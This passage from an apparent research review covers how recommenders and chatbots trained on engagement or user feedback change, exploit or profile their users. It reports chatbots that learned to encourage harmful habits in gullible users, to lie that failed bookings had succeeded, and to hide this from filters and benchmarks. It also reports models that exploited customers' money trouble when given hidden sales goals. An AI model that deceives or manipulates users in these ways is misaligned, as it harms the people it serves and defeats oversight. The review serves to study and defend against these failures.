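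| Privileged reward | One set of values picked by the designer | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Left alone | Left alone |

Final reward scores every action by the person's final preferences, on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. It gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because it ignores any objections they had earlier. Even with a horizon of one step, the system scores higher by converting Bob, since the converted Bob rates the push at 100 and the original Bob would have rated inaction at only 10. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles this objective because raters judge an answer after reading it, which is why training can reward sycophancy.

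Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed without the system. But people sometimes change for the worse on their own. If a man would have grown more bitter without the system, it serves the preferences he would have had then. It also makes Derek a poet, because without its help he would still have wanted to be one.

The constrained version of real-time reward rules out influence by definition, which leaves inaction as the only permitted policy in most of the paper's examples. If beliefs count as part of a cognitive state, it forbids even tutoring software.

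Myopic reward permits clickbait, as described above, and gives up the useful things a system could do by planning ahead. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right values, but the designer has to know which values those are. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person in that condition and ask. A system serving one privileged set of values may still lead the person away from them, as it does if the designer privileges Derek's ambition.

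Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve under one of these reward functions without making it worse under another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

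Such agreement is uncommon. Under ParetoUD, every version of a person that the system could produce has a veto, including versions that never come to exist. A single fanatical version could block a policy that all the others want.

The paper gives a reason to expect that no other formula will solve the problem. In its example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is exercising and full of energy, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, so a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the system to convert Bob.

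The two cases look the same partly because the model's reward functions score the system's actions but cannot directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. The cases would differ if the model included Diana's wish, while still on the couch, to become someone who exercises, and Bob's dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such meta-preferences to the model.

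### When nobody's preferences change

So far a click has counted as a sign of what the person wants at that moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption. In their model, the platform can make the user worse off even though her preferences never change and it aims only to make her happy.

They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

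The model divides the user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a forward-looking part, system 2, whose preferences count as her real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. Four quantities describe the feed and her alternatives:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while she is still interested.
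- $W$ is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 remains interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. Impulse then carries her through another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs her $W$. Her expected net value $S$ and the expected session length $T$, if she visits at all, are

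$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$. With $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$, four possible feeds give these results:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
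| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two feeds produce sessions of the same length, but she gets no net benefit from the very moreish one and twice her original benefit from the other. If the very moreish feed became any more so, a visit would leave her worse off and she would stop coming. As moreishness increased, engagement would therefore rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero net value.

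Moreish content can sometimes benefit her. Suppose that in the same example each item's value also rises with its moreishness, from 2 at $p = 0$ towards 3 as $p$ approaches 1. Her net value then peaks at about 6.5, in sessions of about six items. A platform maximising engagement would at first increase her net value by making items more moreish, but it would continue past the peak until sessions averaged more than 14 items and her net value again fell to zero.

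According to the paper, if the feed with the most engagement is worse for the user than another available feed, then either it is more moreish or it holds her interest longer with items of lower value. A long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video has the second fault without being addictive. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising her welfare. Counting visitors as well as minutes can help a platform tell which situation it is in, because longer sessions with fewer people choosing to visit suggest a moreish feed.

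Her ending up with zero rather than a loss depends on system 2 correctly predicting the average value of a visit and keeping her away when it is negative. A user who overestimates that value could keep coming back at a loss. Someone whose friends send her the videos through another app could also lose, because she never decides whether to visit.

### Whether the user can steer back

A user who knows that the feed learns from her could try to train it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) generalises the Kleinberg model to study what this would require. In this model, the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, her system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm infers from her decisions what sort of user she is.

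One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes each time she accepts the singer, and for 5 minutes when she is offered calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless she refuses more than three times in four, which brings the expected time below 5 minutes. Each time she refuses, she gives up music she enjoys. It is also harder for her to distinguish herself from other listeners if most of them are happy with the singer.

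Shirali proves that the outcome depends on how far ahead the user looks. If she looks beyond a critical horizon, she gains more from the refusals than she loses, and she can steer the algorithm towards calm music. Otherwise, her best response is to go along with the algorithm's objective. The critical horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings her no benefit, can shorten it considerably.

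This makes the user less passive than Bob, but it assumes she is quite competent. She has to commit to a strategy that the algorithm can work out, and a tired person at midnight may not be able to do that.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

A system may never act on an incentive, as with the chatbot in the online shop. To learn to act on it, the algorithm has to link an early action to a much later reward, despite everything else that affects engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most deployed recommenders still maximised only immediate engagement. The next section describes systems that learned to change or exploit artificial users.

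The results also depend on how easily the invented users change. Bob converts the first time he sees a conspiracy theory. If each push had only a one in 100 chance of converting him, with the other numbers unchanged, pushing would increase the system's total reward only if it planned at least 124 steps ahead. At a one in 10,000 chance, it would have to plan more than 12,000 steps ahead. How easily content changes real people has to be measured, and it probably differs between musical tastes and political convictions. The Kleinberg model assumes that users cannot change at all, though its authors acknowledge that real users form habits.

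The two theories predict different evidence. People whose preferences a system has changed may be quite satisfied afterwards, so only a comparison with their earlier preferences would reveal the change. If the system has instead exploited their impulses, they will regret the time they spent, and their preferences will be the same as before. Researchers have measured gaps between what people engage with and what they say they want. These fit the Kleinberg model well, but measuring a gap once cannot show that anyone's preferences have changed. The remedies also differ. Shortening a system's horizon might protect Bob, but it would not help the guest with the crisps.

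## Simulations: systems that learn to change or exploit artificial users

Simulations let researchers test whether a system learns to act on an incentive to influence users. This is hard to test on the public, because researchers would have to release a system that might harm people and then measure preferences that nobody can observe directly. In a simulation, they can read the artificial users' preferences from the program, and they can expose identical users to several recommenders and compare the outcomes.

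### A recommender that changes its own audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms whose behaviour changes the data they receive. A news recommender can change who visits, for instance by showing inflammatory articles that attract extreme readers and drive moderate ones away. It can also change what the same readers click on. As in Russell's argument, either change may make clicks easier to predict. Such auto-induced shifts are not always bad. For example, a good collision alarm makes the driver brake, which prevents the collision it predicted.

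Myopic training is supposed to keep a system from seeking such shifts. Krueger and colleagues checked this with two very simple tasks. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. In one, a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
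| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more now than cooperating, whatever the system did last time, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. A myopic system, which considers only its current reward, should always defect. A system that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its position later, as a recommender would if it showed people unwelcome articles to change their tastes. In the other task, the system guesses two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess at one makes the other easier to guess next time.

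Learners trained in the ordinary way nearly always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, an outer loop of training that adjusts the training itself. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the inner training still rewarded each one only for the present step.

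Some learners happen to cooperate more than others and later collect higher rewards, so the outer loop ranks them highly and copies them. An operator makes a similar selection when it runs several myopic feeds for a month and keeps the one with the most watch time. Selection of this kind can make a system non-myopic even when its learning algorithm is myopic.

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without meta-learning. They tried Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, and set it to consider only immediate reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it credited cooperation in the current step with reward that cooperation in the previous step had earned.

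The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment. A learner that changes its users for later benefit then moves on before the benefit arrives, and a competing learner gets it instead. Context swapping worked in both unit tests, except that some small populations of learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site.

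On that site, a small neural network predicts what kind of article each visitor will click and puts that kind at the top. Seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users return more often if they like what they see. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and more. After a few hundred steps, the whole audience was usually a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

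Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the site, so users would have changed under ordinary training too. The comparison between training methods is the useful result, because both used the same reward.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first posted in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans considered recommenders designed to plan ahead. They define user tampering as changing a user's opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. They use a causal influence diagram, which has arrows from each variable to whatever it affects. One path runs from a recommendation to a click to a reward, as the designers intended. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and rewards. A system that can get more reward through the second path has an influence incentive. The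 diagram shows opinions separately from clicks because the same click can come from different states of mind, as with Brown's twelve-second pause.

Under one definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change anyone. Researchers can simulate such a world but could hardly create one on a real platform.

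Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five users. The "strong left" one starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking articles from her own side rises, to a maximum of 75%. This rule is based on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

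They trained the recommender by Q-learning with a long horizon. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles and used the responses to work out what sort of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked but which polarised them.
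3. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist, whom the rule did not affect, the centrist articles he already liked. The system also used this strategy with four users who had not been part of the training.

This can increase total clicks. If eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to the 75% maximum, showing her those eight and then 22 left-wing articles yields an average of 17.3 clicks, 0.8 from the right-wing articles and 16.5 from the left-wing ones. Showing her only left-wing articles yields an average of 12.

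In the actual simulation the gain was smaller. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever has done best, and the two earned similar rewards. They see this as further reason for concern, because training repeatedly settled on the harmful strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. It could equally mean that tampering adds little reward. The comparison can't show which reading is right, because the random phase included about three opposing articles and so must have polarised users a little by accident.

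The main weakness is the polarisation rule, which gives the recommender a reliable way to change the simulated users, who have no other influences. The thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* later studied deliberate manipulation by the operator, using recommenders rewarded for polarising or depolarising simulated users.

### Learning how people change from their clicks

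A company checking a new feed for such effects would not know the rules by which its users change. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose learning these rules from records of what people were shown and what they chose. Their model estimates a user's current preferences from her history, then predicts her next choice using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions better match the choices she made. To forecast the effect of an untried recommender, the model predicts her choice from that recommender's first list, adds the predicted choice to her history as if she had made it, and repeats the process.

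They tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. All users start with preferences near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 and 270 degrees choose less erratically, so a system can get more engagement from them. This gives the system the incentive Russell described to make people more predictable. Users also gradually adapt their preferences to what they expect to be shown. Trained on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the model estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

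To judge a feed's effects, Carroll and colleagues name some courses of change that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ under recommender $\pi$. Her preferences at that step are $u_t^{\pi}$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the preferences she would have had on the safe course. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences. If a video is worth 8 under her actual preferences and 3 under the safe ones, it adds 5 to the distance.

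They use two safe courses. In one, she keeps the preferences she started with. In the other, called the natural shift, her preferences change as they would if a recommender showed her items at random. The penalised recommender is rewarded for engagement and, with equal weight, for the value of the same items under each of these two sets of preferences. The table gives the results with the true simulated users. Apart from rounding, the last column is the sum of the others.

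| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Plain reinforcement learning had a total score 35% worse than the myopic recommender's, which was 40% worse than the penalised recommender's. Plain reinforcement learning got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle, where they clicked on things that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less far.

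These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise the same total they used to judge it. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with plain reinforcement learning. A company would probably not call that loss slight, although Carroll and colleagues do.

Testing the method when the true rules are unknown is more telling. A penalised recommender trained only inside the learned model still scored 15.52 with the true users. The model was less reliable about harmful systems. It estimated a total of 7.17 for an unpenalised recommender whose true total was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but an engineer looking at the estimate alone would have thought the feed about twice as good as it was.

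The natural shift is also a rather arbitrary baseline. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to know how someone's preferences would develop if she could consider everything available, but they use random recommendations as a practical substitute. A random feed draws on the platform's own catalogue, so if most of the videos are sensational, the "natural" viewer has seen mostly sensational videos. In the simulation, the random feed moved users towards the opposite side of the circle from the trained feeds, so a recommender that left users' preferences unchanged would also count as departing from the natural shift. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will apply to some harmless changes, such as a new love of cello music. They suggest treating a large distance from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate.

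### Amplification without a plan

The myopic recommender's effect on its users suggests that preferences can shift even when the system does not plan ahead. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) examined this case in *A framework for understanding preference amplification in recommender systems* (2021). Their recommender scores items by how likely the user is to be interested and shows high-scoring items more often. The user responds, her interests drift slightly towards recommendations she likes and away from those she doesn't, and the cycle repeats.

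Researchers proved that, without outside intervention, a user's preferences never settle at a stable point, however mild the drift. A slight initial liking for one category leads to more and more of it, an effect they call preference amplification. In simulations with synthetic and real data, the effect was stronger when the recommender chose less randomly and favoured its top-scoring items. It also occurred with harmful material that made up only a small part of the catalogue, provided that the user had some initial taste for it. Making the system plan less far ahead would not help, because it already responds only to the user's present interests.

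The same researchers also ran an experiment on a large video service. They lowered the ranking of borderline nudity for people who were consistently seeing a lot of it, and their overall engagement rose by 2%. This shows that a feed's errors about what people want can reduce the company's engagement too. It doesn't show that the feed had amplified anyone's taste for nudity, since some of these people may never have wanted it.

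### Chatbots that learned whom to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replaced the numerical users with language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The chatbot talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process.

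The simulated users talked to the chatbot to get therapy for problems such as gambling, to book tickets, to ask whether to try something risky, or to ask about politics. At first, the chatbot could get positive feedback from every user by harmful means. Within a few rounds it was encouraging therapy users' violence and drug use. It told one simulated pharmacist that selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets was a clever plan. When its booking tool failed, it told users, who could not see the failure, that the booking had succeeded.

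Most people would not reward a therapist for this, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that bad advice could earn their approval. Notes in the chatbot's memory described these users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

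In another version, half the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them only by saying that they liked red while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the gameable users even faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. When the conversations began identically, it used the users' replies to tell them apart, though less accurately, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the rest. A company could therefore remove all sensitive information from its user models and still have this problem if some harmless detail correlated with the weakness.

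The chatbot looked only one or two turns ahead and exploited people as they were, so it is closer to the guest with the crisps than to Bob in the previous section. This is partly why the researchers chose the name "feedback gaming" instead of "tampering". They also tried having the chatbot plan up to ten turns ahead, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Since the method was evidently bad at longer planning, it is hard to tell whether such planning would lead to more harmful behaviour.

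They tried two remedies:

- **Mixing in safety training.** They added examples from standard safety datasets to each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** Another language model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers had told the filter that hiding errors counted as deception, but it still missed much of this subtler behaviour.

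Ordinary benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as it had before training. When asked to reason on a hidden scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This adds to the difficulty of establishing intent, because an investigator who relied on the scratchpad would find mostly benevolent motives.

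The simulated users are the weakest part of the study. A prompt made them gullible, the booking tool always failed, and in the conversations about risky activities the users who went ahead always had a good time. Williams and colleagues admit that some of this is unrealistic, but reply that a small minority of real people who reward bad advice is enough to produce the behaviour. That is a good answer to the objection that most users are sensible, but it assumes that the minority's approval outweighs whatever else a company trains for. The nearest real case is the 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users, described in a later section.

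### What followed: simulated markets and hidden sales goals

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, who each chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the models on the majority's choices. Although they instructed the models to stay truthful, misleading or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons.

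The absolute increases were small. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's social media posts, a relative increase of 189%, and fell in the other model's posts. Misrepresentation in the second model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

El and Zou also tested their results on real people, which is rare in this field. Participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred them at almost the same rate, so the simulation predicted human choices well in this case. The test does not show that the false claims caused this preference. The messages were also the same for everyone, so the test supports the concern about simple objectives more than the concern about personal data.

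In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models exploit personal weaknesses without special training. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended in everyday situations, then gave the model a hidden instruction to get the customer to choose the other one. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentions that money is very tight. The model always recommended the refund without the instruction, but with it, the model cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

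Each message was paired with one in which the customer reported the opposite, for instance that money was not an issue. The researchers measured targeting as how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation of the vulnerable customer than of the other customer. Among nine open models, the figure was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. It was negative for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, and there was no effect for those who had nobody to ask. Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers in money trouble or distress. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the operator's option, so current models need not behave this way.

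In Williams and colleagues' study, the targeting emerged from feedback, whereas here an operator told the models to make a sale and the models chose how to do it. The simulated customers were fixed messages, and no actual purchases took place.

### Where the susceptibility comes from

In all the training studies before 2025, the researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulations. If opposing articles had not polarised the simulated users, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender would have had nothing to exploit. If interests faded as quickly as they grew, the drift that Facebook's researchers assumed would not build up. The simulations show that common training methods find such weaknesses when they exist, but not how many people have them or how strongly. Some newer work tries to address this by fitting the artificial users to real ones.

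Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, used about a million recorded interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app, and a second dataset from the Chinese service Kuaishou. They borrowed from economics the idea that past consumption of an addictive good raises the value of consuming more, and fitted this equation:

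$$\hat{p} = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCT + \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the user's estimated preference for the current video, $C$ is a measure of how long she watches it, $T$ is her accumulated watching earlier in the session, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The first two terms describe enjoyment that levels off, and $w$ is the strength of addiction, which was above zero in both datasets. The build-up lasted 6.7 minutes on average in one dataset and 4.9 in the other, after which users tired. Data from a shopping site showed almost no such pattern. Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate these users, and found that a more varied video feed reduced the addictive pattern.

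This is an improvement, because the data determine the size of the effect. It is less certain that the effect is addiction. People who are enjoying a session for any reason will watch for longer and like the next video more, which would make $w$ positive even if one video had no influence on the next. The preference score also includes the share of the video watched, so watch time appears on both sides of the equation.

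Other researchers use language models to simulate users who start with real people's histories and can then change. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) created 25,000 such users from Amazon purchase records and retrained the recommenders on their choices 15 times. The users saw a narrower range of products over time, though the range narrowed less with newer recommenders that generate a code for each item instead of scoring a fixed list. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated film viewers who saw only action and horror films began to rate those genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations.

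No formula made the simulated viewers in *SimUSER* susceptible, but their susceptibility came from the language model rather than from people. A model whose memory contains a long list of horror films may simply infer that it is playing a horror fan.

Two comparisons found that simulated users behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators behaved very differently from real users on coding and writing tasks. Flattery may earn a chatbot more reward from overly agreeable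 simulated users than from real ones, so simulations like Williams and colleagues' could overstate how easily the behaviour emerges. But neither comparison measured whether simulated preferences change over time as human ones do, which matters most for judging the recommender simulations.

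## Prediction studies: what personal data reveals about a person

Researchers can look up the preferences of artificial users they build, but a company has to infer a real person's preferences from what she has clicked, bought or written. People who worry about steering assume that companies can do this well. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested that assumption for more than a decade, and their results depend heavily on what they tried to predict.

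### Traits from Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, 170 each on average. Many had also taken psychological tests through an app called myPersonality. The researchers made a table with a row for each person, a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and a 1 wherever a person had liked the item. They compressed each row to at most 100 numbers, used regression to predict a trait from those numbers, and tested the predictions on people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

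The model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and African Americans from white Americans in 95%. An accuracy of 88% means that when the model compares a random gay man with a random straight man, it gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. Finding gay men in a whole population is harder, because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay according to their profiles. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags half of the 43 gay men among 1,000 men will also flag about 46 straight men, so about two-thirds of the men flagged will be straight.

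An advertiser might be happy with that list because it contains about seven times the usual share of gay men. For the men on it, the wrong guesses may matter as much as the correct ones. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even a wrong prediction could endanger someone's life.

Hiding the obvious clues would have done little to protect users' privacy. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on likes for popular items such as Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, although the two have no obvious connection.

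Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and lower for the other three standard traits. If scores follow bell curves, predictions with a correlation of 0.43 would correctly identify which of two random people scored higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When people took the openness test twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50, so the Likes predicted a person's score nearly as well as a repeat test did. But the test was a poor benchmark because the whole questionnaire had only 20 items for five traits.

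*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a similar model's judgments with those of people's friends. Among 86,220 volunteers, the model's judgments correlated with self-ratings at 0.56 and the friends' judgments at 0.49. At those correlations, the model would correctly pick which of two random people rated themselves higher on a trait about 69% of the time, and a friend about 66%. *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (Stanford News, 2015) reports that the computer needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a relative and 300 for a spouse.

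The comparison was slightly unfair to the friends, who filled in a 10-item form while the volunteers rated themselves on 100 items. The model had also learned from thousands of self-ratings how people describe themselves, which may differ from how they seem to others. However, the model's judgments also predicted outcomes such as substance use better than the friends' did, which partly answers this objection.

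Later work has found somewhat weaker relationships. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait. With correlations in that range, a model would correctly pick which of two people scores higher on a trait 59% to 63% of the time. That accuracy is useful for sending a million advertisements, but it falls far short of knowing a person better than their spouse does.

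### Facts and traits from ordinary text

Training the Likes models required data from thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. A language model can guess a stranger's traits from text without that preparation, because its general training covers how people of different ages, places and occupations write.

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details from real Reddit profiles. Their first guesses about attributes such as location, income and sex were correct up to 85% of the time, and the right answer was among their top three guesses up to 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and took 1/240 of the time. Standard anonymisation of the text did not prevent these inferences. The figures probably understate what current models can do, since the study used models from 2023.

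Personality seems harder to infer from what people write than their home town. A complaint about a particular tram line more or less identifies the writer's city, but it need not show how conscientious she is. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging 867 words each, and had the models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The researchers then repeated the test without the posts.

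The posts often made little difference. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's average error for openness fell from 0.58 without the posts to 0.50 with them. Two much smaller models had errors of 0.47 without any posts, because most people in this sample scored high on openness and a generic answer fit them. GPT-4 in effect described nearly everyone as open, so it was off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

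The models were old or small by 2026 standards, and 867 words is a small sample. Errors at the extremes still matter for steering, because a system that looks for unusually anxious or lonely people needs to be accurate about them. But it may not need a personality estimate at all. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users identified the ones it could exploit from only a note that they liked red.

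### Centaur and the next choice

A system might influence a choice more effectively by predicting the choice itself. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict people's choices across much of experimental psychology. They rewrote 160 experiments on gambling, memory, planning and other tasks as text. The experiments had 60,092 participants, who made more than 10 million choices. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the participants' responses, holding back a tenth of the participants for testing.

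Centaur predicts each choice from the task and the same participant's earlier choices in it. The researchers scored it by the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%, compared with 57% for the psychological models and 56% for Llama. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama did on tasks absent from Centaur's training, including logical reasoning problems.

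This is an impressive model of people in general, but less clearly a model of any one person, because its only data on that person are a few minutes of button presses. Its accuracy is also hard to compare with the person's own consistency, because someone who repeats a learning task has already learned it.

A model can also predict people's choices well without behaving as they do, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows with a slot machine task. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap after 50 turns. A trivial model that predicts the player will repeat their last choice does well, because a player who adapts changes machine only occasionally. If the same model plays by itself, it may stay with the wrong machine for the rest of the game.

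Centaur had a milder version of this fault. It predicted the next choice better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted less after the swap, and in some runs never adapted. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model rather than from people. On a second task, where people explore more when they have more turns left, Namazova and colleagues used human data and again found that Centaur did not behave like the participants. Binz and colleagues had reported that it did in the same experiment.

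*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well but disputes whether this makes it a theory of the mind. For steering people's choices, this question matters less than whether the model still predicts correctly after part of the situation changes.

### Simulated copies of real people

Other researchers give a language model a long description of one person and ask it to answer as she would. Such copies, often called digital twins, are already a business. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the copies. On 150 questions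 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were as follows:

| Basis of the answer | Matches the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
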